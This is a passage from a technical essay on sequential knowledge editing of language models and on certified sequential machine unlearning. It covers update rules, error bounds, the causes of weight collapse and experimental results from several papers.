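- Batch-equivalent: Δⱼ₊₁ = Δⱼ + λ₁(r − Δⱼk)kᵀAⱼ₊₁⁻¹. The editor also subtracts Δⱼk, the part of the wanted change that earlier edits have already made for this key.

The third rule reproduces the joint patch exactly. The joint patch for j edits satisfies ΔⱼAⱼ = λ₁RKᵀ. One more edit adds λ₁r kᵀ to the right-hand side, so the new joint patch is (ΔⱼAⱼ + λ₁r kᵀ)Aⱼ₊₁⁻¹. Replacing Aⱼ with Aⱼ₊₁ − λ₁kkᵀ gives the third rule.

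This is recursive least squares. Each row of W is a list of unknowns, each key specifies which combination of them the editor observes, and the wanted value is the reading. A is the inverse covariance, and it grows by one term per reading, just as in navigation. The bracket r − Δⱼk equals v − Wⱼk, which is the prediction error, the wanted value minus what the current matrix returns. The original weights are the first guess, and A₀ represents the editor's confidence in them. In these terms, a history-agnostic editor resets its covariance before every edit.

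The bracket also shows that the second rule differs little from the third. If an editor measures each residual from the current matrix, towards a target that doesn't depend on earlier edits, it gets v − Wⱼk without any subtraction, so its history-regularised rule is already batch-equivalent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved the equivalence of one-time and sequential editing earlier, in *The Labyrinth and the Thread*, starting from AlphaEdit, which Liu and colleagues class as history-regularised. The equivalence fails when the editor searches for its keys and targets on a model that earlier edits have changed, because the pairs then differ from those in the joint patch. Liu and colleagues avoid this by keeping a copy of the original weights and computing every pair from it.

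If the president changes twice, recursive least squares receives the same key with two different values, treats them as two measurements of one constant, and settles on a value between them. Even the joint patch is therefore wrong. The remedy, also used in limited-memory filters, is to remove the old pair. Because A and λ₁RKᵀ are sums, a developer who kept that pair can subtract its terms and recompute Δ. Because the key comes from the subject, different facts about one subject can also conflict, which Liu and colleagues list as an open problem.

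### An example with one weight

Suppose W is a single number that starts at 0. Let the preserved energy λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ be 10, λ₁ and every key be 1, and every residual be held at 1. The first edit moves the weight by 1/(10 + 1), or 0.09, under all three rules. A history-agnostic editor adds another 1/11 for the second edit, and a history-regularised one adds 1/12. The batch-equivalent editor first subtracts the 0.09 already achieved and adds 0.91/12. After many edits, the weight has moved this far:

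| Edits | History-agnostic | History-regularised | Batch-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 9.09 | 2.35 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 90.9 | 4.57 | 0.99 |

The joint patch never passes 1, which is the value that every edit called for. The history-agnostic editor has overshot ninefold after 100 edits.

Most of the contrast depends on the assumption that the residual stays fixed at 1. If each editor instead measured the gap from the current weight to a target of 1, the history-agnostic weight would approach 1 and stay there, and the history-regularised column would match the batch-equivalent one. With a fixed residual, every edit calls for as much change as the first, however far the weight has already moved. This is a reasonable assumption for a long series of new facts that the model gets wrong, but a poor one for a hundred edits to the same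 fact.

The linear, logarithmic and constant bounds that Liu and colleagues prove for whole matrices follow the same pattern. Let C_r and C_k be the largest residual and key lengths, λ_min the smallest eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ, and α a lower limit on how strongly the keys cover every direction. The size of the weights can then exceed its original value by at most

- t·C_r / (2√λ_min) for history-agnostic editing
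- (C_r·C_k/α)·(1 + log t) for history-regularised editing
- C_r·C_k/α for batch-equivalent editing

The first bound grows steadily because each step can be as large as the last. The second grows logarithmically because step s is at most proportional to 1/s. In the third, the editor divides the sum of all edits by a matrix that grows as fast as the sum.

All three bounds require residuals and keys of limited size. Once the weights are large, the residuals and keys can grow with them, and each edit then adds a fraction of the weights' current size instead of a fixed amount. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing* (2026) proves that common update rules can make the weights grow exponentially without explicit control. Both papers are therefore compatible with linear growth followed by an explosion. In the error recursion, ρ would start near 1 and rise above it.

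### Ten thousand edits, one at a time

Liu and colleagues tested the rules with 10,000 edits, one per step, on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. They measured success, the share of edited prompts for which the new answer is the model's most likely one; generality, the same share for paraphrases of those prompts; and locality, the share of unrelated prompts that still get their original answer.

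The three rules ranked in the order the bounds suggest. History-agnostic editors broke down within a few hundred edits, history-regularised ones lasted for thousands, and batch-equivalent ones kept working throughout. With history-regularised MEMIT, the weights grew sharply around edit 6,000, and the model's accuracy at classifying sentence sentiment fell at the same point. The table gives results for batch-equivalent MEMIT on Qwen3-8B with two standard sets of facts, CounterFact and ZsRE. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

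| Measure | CounterFact, 1,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | ZsRE, 1,000 edits | ZsRE, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (%) | 98.8 | 91.3 | 94.8 | 90.9 |
| Generality (%) | 54.4 | 49.0 | 89.1 | 84.5 |
| Locality (%) | 11.3 | 8.8 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
| MMLU (%) | 72.5 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 70.5 |
| Sentiment (%) | 83.0 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 82.5 |
| Weight norm, layer 4 | 170 | 212 | 168 | 208 |
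| Weight norm, layer 8 | 191 | 214 | 191 | 209 |

General ability hardly changed. MMLU fell two points after the CounterFact edits, but scores come in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions per test, so the fall would amount to about four answers.

Locality on CounterFact was already low after 1,000 edits, at 11.3%, and fell to 8.8%. On Llama 3, methods that store corrections outside the weights leave the model itself unchanged, yet they scored at most 21.6% on the same measure. Even an unedited model therefore probably scores far below 100%, so the low starting level doesn't mean that editing had destroyed nine in ten unrelated answers. The fall, of more than a fifth, is more informative than the starting level.

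The weights in layer 4 grew by a quarter, which is consistent with the bound. In the one-weight example, the batch-equivalent curve flattens only once the edits outweigh the preserved energy. By default, MEMIT gives the preserved keys a weight of 15,000 and each edit a weight of 1, so the curve may still be rising at 10,000 edits.

Success drops from 98.8 to 91.3% whether the edits are applied sequentially or jointly. Applied all at once, 2,000 CounterFact edits succeed 97.6% of the time and 10,000 edits 91.3%, exactly as in the sequential run. Success falls because more facts have to share the same matrices and their keys overlap, not because sequential edits accumulate error. Any sequential method that reproduces the joint patch will therefore have the same loss.

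Other editors did worse, though the margin depended on the dataset. After 6,000 edits to Llama 3, a recent history-aware method called HSE had a success rate of 64.6% on CounterFact, compared with 96.4% for batch-equivalent MEMIT. On ZsRE, the two methods scored almost the same, at 97.8% and 97.7%. Running a separate small fine-tune for each fact had reduced all three scores to zero by the 300th fact. Liu and colleagues give no error bars for these results because, they say, randomness matters little in this field.

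### Rounding errors and several layers

The equivalence holds in exact arithmetic. Liu and colleagues also ran the batch-equivalent rule in ordinary 32-bit precision, in three versions, and compared success after 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B:

| Calculation | CounterFact (%) | ZsRE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint patch | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| Weights computed afresh from W₀ at each step | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| Inverse of A computed afresh, weights updated recursively | 88.2 | 88.1 |
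| Both updated recursively | 81.2 | 83.9 |

Rounding alone lowers the fully recursive version's CounterFact score by ten points. The drop was only 2.3 points after 2,000 edits, so a short test would have made the rounding look harmless. The version that matches the joint patch keeps running totals of A and λ₁RKᵀ and calculates the weights from the original matrix each time, so errors in the previous weights don't carry over.

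That accuracy takes computing time. A fresh calculation inverts a matrix with 14,336 rows at every step, which takes around 3 seconds per edit for five layers. Because the fully recursive version avoids this inversion, it finished 10,000 edits to Llama 3 in about 9 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 16 for ordinary MEMIT. Memory is a smaller concern, since the recursive version stores about 0.8 gigabytes for the inverse and 0.2 for the original weights per edited layer, however many edits there are.

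The proof also assumes a single edited layer, or several layers that each have their own fixed objective. MEMIT's original algorithm spreads each edit over several layers, and changing one layer alters the keys that reach the next, so the stored totals for later layers go out of date. On Qwen3-8B, the joint patch's success rate was 92.1% on CounterFact and 91.3% on ZsRE. Sequential editing reached 89.7% and 88.8% with targets computed from the original model, and 93.8% and 98.3% with targets computed from the current, edited model. Using the edited model takes account of earlier corrections, as an extended Kalman filter does. The joint patch is therefore optimal only for its own least-squares objective, and a sequential method can beat it at storing facts.

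### Why edited weights collapse

Growth in the weights doesn't by itself explain why a model loses its grammar or general knowledge. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation in the structure of the weight matrices. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple mappings. Each mapping takes the part of the input that lies along one direction, multiplies it by a number called the singular value, and sends the result along one output direction.

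The paper reports three experiments on Llama 3. The first rebuilt the matrices from only the largest mappings, which make up 5% of the total of all singular values, and the model recovered about 63% of its original score on language tests. The second added random changes of equal size to different groups of input directions. Changes to the dominant directions damaged the model badly, while changes to the weakest had little effect. The third applied 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds of 100. By round 20, the dominant directions had rotated almost 90 degrees and the model had collapsed.

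The timing in the last experiment weakens the case that this rotation causes the collapse. Test scores fell quickly after round 10, but the dominant part's overall similarity to the original dropped sharply only after about round 15, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have had no warning. Individual directions did turn gradually before round 15.

A better test is to protect the dominant directions and check whether the model still works. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues do this with a filter called REVIVE, which removes from each update every component that reads from or writes to a dominant direction. After 10,000 ZsRE edits in rounds of 100, MEMIT's success rate on Llama 3 was 0.08% without the filter and 83% with it. In GPT-J, a norm of the edited matrix rose from 106 to 20,947 without the filter and to 163 with it. This is strong evidence that the filter works, but it doesn't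 show why, because removing components also makes every update smaller. The experiment with random changes of equal size is better evidence that direction matters.

*Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes collapse in terms of angles. It treats the rows of a weight matrix as points on a sphere and measures how evenly they are spread. Sharp changes in the spread coincided with editing failures across six methods. The paper's filter, SPHERE, weakens the part of each update that lies along the main directions of the weights, much as REVIVE does.

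Limiting the norm of the weights also helps. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing* reports that rescaling the weights' norm delays collapse more than fourfold. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) adds a norm penalty to the editing objective, stops the search for each target value early, and reaches 10,000 edits without losing performance on downstream tasks.

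The norm can reveal some kinds of damage, but it doesn't measure drift, because a model can change while the norm stays constant. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, multiply the matrix by a rotation instead of adding an update. This preserves its norm and its condition number, the ratio between its largest and smallest nonzero singular values. They report that edited models keep about 96% of their general abilities. To illustrate the principle, they also applied a series of random rotations, and both numbers again stayed constant. Random rotations would nevertheless scramble every value in the store.

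### Edits per patch

Liu and colleagues are much less optimistic about filters that act on finished updates. They tested four of them, including SPHERE, on history-agnostic AlphaEdit, and each delayed collapse by at most a few hundred edits. In their analysis, a filter that only shrinks updates leaves the growth rate of the underlying editor unchanged.

Liu and colleagues applied one edit per patch, so a few hundred edits were a few hundred patches. The REVIVE tests applied 10,000 edits in groups of 100, which makes only 100 patches, so REVIVE's success doesn't necessarily contradict their finding. Liu and colleagues didn't test REVIVE, and these results don't show whether it would still succeed over 10,000 separate patches.

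The same difference appears with other methods on Llama 3. AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits at one per patch, but at 100 per patch the model's general abilities lasted until about edit 8,000. RLEdit, which trains a second network to propose updates, had zero success after 6,000 single edits, but in another team's tests it held up over 20,000 edits in 200 patches of 100. These comparisons are rough because the set-ups differ in other ways. Still, each group of 100 is a joint patch, so it makes sense that larger groups lose less per edit. They don't make each patch safer, since AlphaEdit lasted for about 2,000 patches of one edit but only about 80 patches of 100.

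Even this pattern may not hold for every editor. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* tested 10,000 edits at 1, 20 and 200 per patch, in several orders. Existing methods collapsed or degraded severely in at least one setting, even with added protection for earlier edits. The paper's own editor, which protects a core set of directions and adjusts the strength of its constraints to the difficulty of each edit, stayed effective in every setting. Results at one patch size are therefore weak evidence about results at another.

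### When earlier edits help later ones

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested RLEdit over 20,000 edits in *More Edits, More Stable*. They found that the longest-lasting editors all standardise the training signal before each update, using a running mean and standard deviation from all edits so far. Removing this step caused immediate collapse. With it, a model that had gone through the first half of a sequence handled the second half better than a model that started at the midpoint.

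Ma and colleagues explain this as recursive estimation. The early edits supply data about what a typical signal looks like, so later updates have the right scale. The estimate here is a pair of statistics, not the weights. For a group of n edits that brings the total to N, the update is

new mean = old mean + (n/N)·(group mean − old mean)

The gain n/N falls towards zero, as it does in the filter that failed to follow a moving constant, so the running mean will lag behind the typical signal if that signal keeps changing as edits alter the model. The proof excludes this by assuming that the changes die away quickly enough. As a check, Ma and colleagues show that the running statistics settle, but this is weak support because a running average of bounded signals changes less and less at each step whether or not the true mean has settled. The method worked for up to 200 patches in experiments,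 but a much longer or more varied sequence could still expose the lag.

### Distance from a clean retrain

Even an exact joint patch can differ from a clean retrain. Liu and colleagues did not run a clean retrain for comparison, but their results suggest a gap from the start. After 1,000 CounterFact edits, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer to 98.8% of the edited prompts but to only 54.4% of the paraphrases. A model trained on text that stated each new fact in many ways should have a much smaller difference.

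The gap probably widens for questions that depend on a fact indirectly. Liu and colleagues point to evidence that edits often change a model's output without giving it knowledge it can reason with. For example, a model may name the new president correctly but still name the previous president's spouse as first lady. This drift is part of δ, the new error per patch, so better handling of earlier edits can't remove it.

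### Edits made for safety

Factual edits are also a poor guide to safety corrections. A subject such as "United States" produces a recognisable key, but a harmful request can take any wording, and the correction has to change the model's response to all such requests. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that ROME and MEMIT are not directly suitable for this. The paper tests DINM, which compares a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe answers, finds where the two differ, and trains the weights there to produce the safe answer.

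Dong and colleagues first found a flaw in the usual way of scoring such edits. Some edited models answered a request for help with a crime by repeating one word, such as "car", which an automatic safety classifier counts as safe. In a test on 50 prompts, the edited versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Ministral gave almost no unsafe answers, but nearly all their output was repetition. Dong and colleagues therefore count both unsafe and repetitive answers as failures.

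They then edited ten unsafe behaviours one after another in each of six models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and tested all ten after every edit. Llama 2 was the only model in which failures fell steadily, as they would if the corrections simply added up. Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3 became severely repetitive. In Ministral the edits interfered with one another, and unsafe answers increased. Qwen2, the most robust model in the earlier tests, improved at first but got worse after the eighth edit.

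Ten safety edits thus did more visible damage than thousands of factual edits made with a good method. DINM has no counterpart to the running matrix A, so nothing in it protects earlier corrections. The experiment used only ten prompts and one random edit order. It also did not include a joint patch, and repetition can appear after the first edit, so part of the damage may come from DINM itself rather than from stacking edits.

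## Sequential unlearning with a proven error bound

For some simple models, researchers can prove an upper limit on the drift from repeated unlearning without computing the clean retrain. Under one update rule, this limit grows with each deletion until the developer has to retrain, while under another it stays constant regardless of the number of deletions.

### Indistinguishable from a retrained model

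Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, call a removal certified if it meets the formal definition of unlearning, which makes the patched model M and a retrained model R (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. For every set S of possible weights, they must satisfy

P(M ∈ S) ≤ e^ε·P(R ∈ S) + δ

and the same condition with M and R exchanged.

This δ is unrelated to the δ for new error in the drift recursion. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, a result that occurs in 1% of retrained models can occur in at most 2.73% of patched ones. An observer who starts out undecided about whether a model was retrained or patched can become about 73% sure, but hardly more.

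A small distance between the weights would not be enough. Guo and colleagues give the example of a model with one weight per training example, each zero unless its example was in the data. If an approximate deletion leaves a weight at 0.001, it is very close to the retrained value of zero, but anyone who sees it can tell that the example was there. The definition therefore needs randomness, and since fitting a simple model always gives the same weights, the developer has to add noise.

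### The Newton update

The method of Guo and colleagues applies to linear models such as logistic regression, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and turns the sum into a probability. Training minimises

L(w) = Σ ℓᵢ(w) + (λn/2)·‖w‖²

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, n is the number of examples, and the second term is a penalty on large weights. This loss is strongly convex, meaning that it has the shape of a bowl that curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. It has a single lowest point, w*, where the gradient is zero.

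Deleting example n removes its loss and its share of the penalty. At w*, the gradient of the remaining loss L′ is therefore −Δ, with

Δ = ∇ℓₙ(w*) + λw*

Let H be the Hessian of L′ at w*, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. After a small move d, the gradient is roughly −Δ + Hd. Setting this to zero gives d = H⁻¹Δ, so the Newton update is

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

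An average is the simplest example. The average of 1, 2 and 6 is 3, which minimises half the sum of squared distances to the three numbers. To delete the 6, take Δ = 3 − 6 = −3 and H = 2, one for each remaining number. The update gives 3 − 3/2 = 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. With squared loss the update is exact, because the gradient is linear in the weights. The update is recursive least squares in reverse, and it subtracts the deleted reading's term from the information matrix.

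With logistic regression, the curvature changes between w* and w⁻, so the gradient at w⁻ is a small leftover u instead of zero. For inputs of length at most 1, Guo and colleagues prove that

‖u‖ ≤ 4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

C is the largest possible size of the gradient of one example's loss, and γ limits how fast the loss's curvature changes. In logistic regression, C is 1 and γ is 1/4, so the bound is 1/(λ²(n − 1)). With a million remaining examples and λ = 0.01, the bound is 0.01. The total training loss has a curvature of at least λ(n − 1), or 10,000, so the patched weights are at most 0.000001 from the retrained ones.

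### Noise that hides the leftover gradient

The direction of the leftover gradient may still reveal the deleted example. Guo and colleagues hide it by adding bᵀw to the loss during training, where b contains one random number per weight, each with standard deviation σ.

A patched model with leftover gradient u does not quite minimise the loss that contains b. It does exactly minimise the loss that contains b − u. The patched model is therefore identical to a retrained model with slightly different noise. If u is short compared with σ, an observer can't tell whether the noise was b or b − u. The removal is (ε, δ)-certified as long as

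‖u‖ ≤ σε/c, with c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

The developer has to add this noise before the first deletion request arrives. A model trained in the ordinary way has σ = 0, so the guarantee can't cover even one approximate removal, except with squared loss, where the removal step leaves no error.

### The error budget

The limit σε/c is an error budget, the total approximation error that the guarantee allows before the model needs retraining. The algorithm of Guo and colleagues for repeated removals keeps a running total β of the leftover gradients:

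1. Train the model with noise b, set β to 0 and compute c.
2. When a request arrives, compute Δ by adding up the loss gradients of the examples to be deleted and their share of the penalty, all at the current weights.
3. Compute the Hessian H from the examples that remain after this and all earlier requests.
4. Delete the rows for the removed examples from the data matrix X.
5. Add γ·‖X‖·‖H⁻¹Δ‖·‖XH⁻¹Δ‖ to β. This is an upper bound on the new leftover gradient, computed from the actual data.
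6. If β now exceeds σε/c, retrain from scratch on the remaining data, with new noise and a new budget.
7. Otherwise, replace w with w + H⁻¹Δ and wait for the next request.

The algorithm checks the error budget before each update, so it never releases a patched model that exceeds it. The total β is a running upper bound on the model's accumulated error, which most patched networks lack.

Suppose ε = 1, δ = 0.0001 and σ = 10, and each removal adds 0.01 to β. Then c = 4.39 and the budget is 10/4.39 = 2.28, so 228 removals fit within it and the 229th triggers a retrain. In the next table, one setting changes at a time.

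| Setting | Budget | Removals before a retrain |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.28 | 228 |
| δ = 0.000001 | 1.88 | 187 |
| ε = 0.5 | 1.14 | 114 |
| σ = 20 | 4.56 | 456 |
| Batches of ten, worst case | 2.28 | 20 |

Removing examples in batches uses up the budget faster because each Newton step has to cover a longer distance. The worst-case bound for removing m examples at once is about m² times the bound for removing one. Ten separate removals add 0.1 to the total bound, but a batch of ten adds 1.0, so only two batches fit in the budget. However, the developer needs only one Hessian per batch. Knowledge edits showed the opposite pattern because each group was solved exactly by least squares, whereas a batch here gets a single approximate step.

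The running total grows linearly because each removal adds its leftover error to the total. This is the case ρ = 1 in the drift recursion, where inherited error does not fade. The leftover errors may partly cancel, but the guarantee has to cover the worst case.

In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, telling handwritten 3s from 8s, the bound computed from the data was several orders of magnitude below the worst-case bound, and the true leftover gradient was much smaller still. The algorithm will therefore often trigger a retrain long before one is necessary. Removing oddly shaped digits used much more of the budget than removing typical ones, so the number of removals possible before a retrain also depends on which data is removed.

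Noise and a strong penalty increase the budget but reduce accuracy. On a million scene photographs, with features from a network trained on other data, a model that could handle more than 10,000 removals had an accuracy of 83.3%, down from 88.6%. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining.

### Deletions from a graph

*Scalable and Certifiable Graph Unlearning* (Yi and Wei, 2024) applies the same budget to models that classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. These models mix each node's features with those of its neighbours and then apply a linear classifier. Deleting a single link changes the mixed features of several nodes, and recomputing them all takes most of the time on a large network. The paper's method, ScaleGUN, saves time by ignoring contributions below a threshold.

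Their bound on the leftover gradient has two parts. The part from the Newton updates accumulates, as before, while the part from the ignored contributions does not, because it depends only on the error in the current features. When the sum exceeds the budget, the algorithm retrains the model and resets the accumulated part to zero.

Yi and Wei removed 100 links one at a time from a citation graph at different thresholds:

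| Threshold | Accuracy before removals (%) | Average number of retrains | Seconds per removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 55.23 | 100 | 3.30 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 57.84 | 100 | 3.60 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 57.84 | 85.3 | 3.31 |
| 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 57.84 | 56.7 | 1.81 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 57.84 | 0 | 0.92 |

Accuracy is the same from the second row down, but the number of retrains falls from one per removal to none. A developer who chose the threshold by accuracy alone could end up with a patching method that retrains the model for every removal.

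On a graph with 1.6 billion links, ScaleGUN removed 5,000 links in 20 seconds, while retraining took 1.91 hours. Most of the time saved comes from mixing features faster, since retraining the classifier takes less than 80 seconds once the features are ready.

### Re-optimising after every deletion

Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, prove a bound that does not grow with the number of deletions. They also study strongly convex losses, with the number of weights p in a fixed proportion to the number of examples n, and they allow the deletion of any fixed fraction of the data, one example at a time. Each deletion starts from the last approximate model and applies

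new w = w − H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the loss over all retained examples.

The full Newton step differs from the update of Guo and colleagues in one term. Suppose earlier deletions have left a gradient u. After the next deletion, the gradient over the retained examples is u − Δ. Guo and colleagues add H⁻¹Δ, which cancels the effect of the new deletion but leaves u in place. The full Newton step adds H⁻¹Δ − H⁻¹u, which also cancels most of u.

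If e is the distance between the last patched model and its clean retrain, the distance after one exact Newton step is at most

c + a·e + b·e²

Here c is the new error from the latest deletion. Both c and a shrink roughly as 1/√n, while b grows no faster than a power of log n. Writing the bound as ρ·e + c gives ρ = a + b·e, which is small as long as e is small. In the simplest case, the proof shows that ρ stays at or below 1/8 for large enough n. At most an eighth of the inherited error then remains after each deletion, and the total levels off at 8/7 of the new error.

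This works because the loss on the retained data is strongly convex, so its only minimum is the clean retrain. An optimiser reaches that minimum from any starting point, so inherited error may make the search longer but doesn't affect the final model.

### Hidden states and sequences of releases

The number of Newton steps per deletion depends on two choices. The first is whether the developer may keep a hidden state. Shang and colleagues add fresh noise to the weights before each release, instead of once during training. In what they call partial unlearning, the developer also keeps the weights without noise as a hidden state and starts the next deletion from them. In perfect unlearning, the developer has only the released model, so its noise becomes part of the inherited error.

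The second choice is what to certify. Pointwise certification compares each released model with its own clean retrain, while pathwise certification compares the whole sequence of releases with a sequence of noisy clean retrains. Pathwise certification is stricter because someone who collects all the releases can combine them. An offset too small to notice in one model may show up in the average of a hundred, because averaging partly cancels the noise.

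For a tolerance τ, the largest distance allowed between the weights before noise and the clean retrain, the noise per weight is roughly

σ = 2τ·√(2 ln(1/δ))/ε for each release

σ = 2τ·√(2T ln(1/δ))/ε for a sequence of T releases

Certifying 100 releases together therefore takes ten times as much noise as certifying each one separately. The table below gives the results for the four combinations, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The last column bounds how much the released model's expected loss on new data can exceed the clean retrain's at the worst point in the sequence.

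| Hidden state | Certification | Newton steps | Tolerance | Noise per weight | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Pointwise | 1 | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Kept | Pathwise | 2 | 1/n | √T/n | √T/n^1.5 |
| Not kept | Pointwise | 2 | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n^1.5 |
| Not kept | Pathwise | 3 | 1/n | √T/n | √T/n^1.5 |

### Why one, two or three steps are enough

With n = 10,000 examples, 5,000 weights and 5,000 deletions, and again ignoring constants and logarithms, a deletion can move the clean retrain by a distance of about 1. The first Newton step reduces the error to about 1/√n, or 0.01. Near the lowest point, each further step roughly squares the error, so the second leaves about 0.0001.

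With a hidden state and pointwise certification, an error tolerance of 0.01 is small enough, and one step meets it. Pathwise certification multiplies the noise by √5,000, or about 71. At a tolerance of 0.01, the noise on each weight would then be about 0.7, nearly as large as a typical weight. Tightening the tolerance to 0.0001 reduces the noise to 0.007 but requires a second step.

Without a hidden state, the total length of the noise also matters, because the next deletion starts that far from the noiseless weights. Noise of 0.01 on each of 5,000 weights has a length of about 0.7. Pointwise certification therefore also uses the tighter tolerance, which cuts this length to 0.007, and two steps are enough. For pathwise certification, the noise is 0.007 per weight, and its length is about 0.5 regardless of dataset size. Two steps leave an error that is about the size of the tolerance and may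 slightly exceed it, and a third step brings the error safely below.

Noise from one release doesn't build up over later ones, because the next deletion removes nearly all of it before adding new noise. Shang and colleagues also construct models for which taking fewer steps fails at some point in the sequence, so the step counts of 1, 2, 2 and 3 can't be lowered in general for these tolerances and noise levels.

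### The gradient check and the fallback

A developer can't measure the distance to a clean retrain that nobody has computed. Strong convexity provides a substitute. If the curvature is at least μ everywhere, then

distance to the clean retrain ≤ ‖g‖/μ

After every Newton step, the algorithm computes the gradient g over the retained data and accepts the model if ‖g‖ ≤ μτ. If the model fails this check after the last permitted Newton step, the algorithm switches to gradient descent, starting from the current weights, or from zero if the loss is lower there. For each descent step, it tries a fixed initial step size and halves it until the loss falls by enough. It repeats these steps until the model passes the check.

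Shang and colleagues prove that, in exact arithmetic, the fallback always finishes. The privacy guarantee therefore holds for every dataset, provided the loss and penalty meet the required conditions. The proofs of speed and accuracy also assume, among other things, that the inputs follow a normal distribution and that the dataset is large enough. Unlucky data or noise increases the computation but doesn't weaken the certificate. The certificate covers only the released weights, so someone who could also see how long a deletion took, or whether the fallback ran, might learn more.

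To save computing time, the algorithm approximates H⁻¹g with the conjugate gradient method, which uses repeated products of H with a vector instead of inverting H. The resulting error is at most an eighth of the tolerance per step.

### Results on simulated data

Shang and colleagues tested only the setting without a hidden state, on logistic regression with simulated data, ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001. Their clearest evidence about inherited error comes from 20 series of 300 deletions, starting from 1,200 examples and 300 weights. The tolerance was 1/1,200. With pathwise certification, the average distances from the clean retrain at the 300th deletion were:

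| Stage | Distance in multiples of the tolerance | Distance in weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first Newton step | 3,347 | 2.8 |
| After the first Newton step | 139 | 0.12 |
| Accepted model, before new noise | 0.028 | 0.00002 |

By the formula above, noise from the previous release has a length of about 3,150 tolerances, so it accounts for most of the starting distance. After a quarter of the data was deleted, the accepted model was still practically identical to the clean retrain. Any accepted model had to end up this close, because the check would have rejected one it couldn't place within one tolerance. The drop in distance from 3,347 to 139 in a single step is more informative about the Newton update.

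A second experiment compared how much arithmetic the methods needed on harder data, in which the inputs varied a thousand times more in one direction than in the others. With pathwise certification, two versions of gradient descent needed 125 and 132 times as much as the Newton method. Of 3,000 deletions, 14 needed the fallback after the third step. The comparison leaves out a full retrain with the same Newton solver. A logistic regression of this size typically takes five to ten Newton steps to train from scratch, so the saving over retraining is probably far smaller than a factor of 100.

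The third experiment measured the loss on new data after deleting a quarter of the examples from datasets of 600 to 4,800. Each doubling of the dataset cut the average worst-case extra loss by a factor of about 2.7 with pointwise certification and 1.9 with pathwise. The theory predicts 2.8 and 2.0, though four dataset sizes are too few to confirm a rate. A clean retrain with the same noise had almost the same extra loss, which suggests that the noise reduces accuracy more than the approximate deletions do.

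### Requests that depend on earlier releases

Shang and colleagues assume in their proofs that the order of deletions doesn't depend on the released models. In practice it may, since people might ask for deletion because of something a released model revealed about them.

Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, show that even a perfect clean retrain can leak deleted data when deletion requests depend on an earlier release. In their example, the model is the sum of the records. One database contains −2, −1 and 2, which sum to −1, and another contains −2, 1 and 2, which sum to 1. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative record asks for deletion, and otherwise everyone with a positive record does. Only the 2 remains in the first database, and only the −2 remains in the second. Someone who knows how people react can therefore work out from the later release alone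 whether the deleted record was −1 or 1. The model had no drift, so closeness to a clean retrain is not always sufficient for privacy.

Chourasia and Shah also object to hidden states, because stored intermediate results can preserve traces of deleted records and reveal them over many releases, even if each release passes a pointwise test. Pathwise certification addresses part of this problem, but only for a number of releases the developer fixes in advance. Chourasia and Shah want protection over an unlimited number, so they rule out hidden states.

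### Large neural networks

The loss of a neural network is not convex, so its gradient no longer bounds the distance to the clean retrain. For example, the loss might have two valleys, and the deleted data might have steered the original model into the left one. Re-optimising on the retained data leads to the bottom of the left valley, but a retrain from scratch might end up in the right one. The gradient is zero at both, so the model passes the check, and further steps will never remove the inherited error. Where the loss curves downwards, a Newton step may also head for a peak or a saddle point instead of a minimum.

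The other conditions don't hold for language models either. The proofs assume the starting model exactly minimises its loss, but developers stop training a language model well before that point. Each Newton step and each check also requires the gradient over all the retained data. Pretraining usually goes through most of its text about once, so computing that gradient once would take roughly as much arithmetic as the clean retrain. The check is practical only for models that are small or that need many passes over their data.

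Yi and Wei also ran ScaleGUN on a two-layer network, for which they have no guarantee. After they removed 10,000 links from their largest graph, the network's accuracy was 62.7%, compared with 62.9% for a retrained model. Similar accuracy can't replace the missing proof, because an observer might still be able to tell the two models apart.

One way to keep the guarantee is to restrict deletion to a linear last layer. If the rest of the network learned only from public data that nobody will ask to delete, the error budget works as before. Otherwise, Guo and colleagues train the rest with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit any single example's influence on the result. The ε values of the two parts then add up. On photographs of house numbers, with ε at about 0.1 and an error budget large enough for ten removals, this combination was 71.2% accurate, compared with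 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy. A removal took 0.27 seconds, while retraining took more than an hour and a half.

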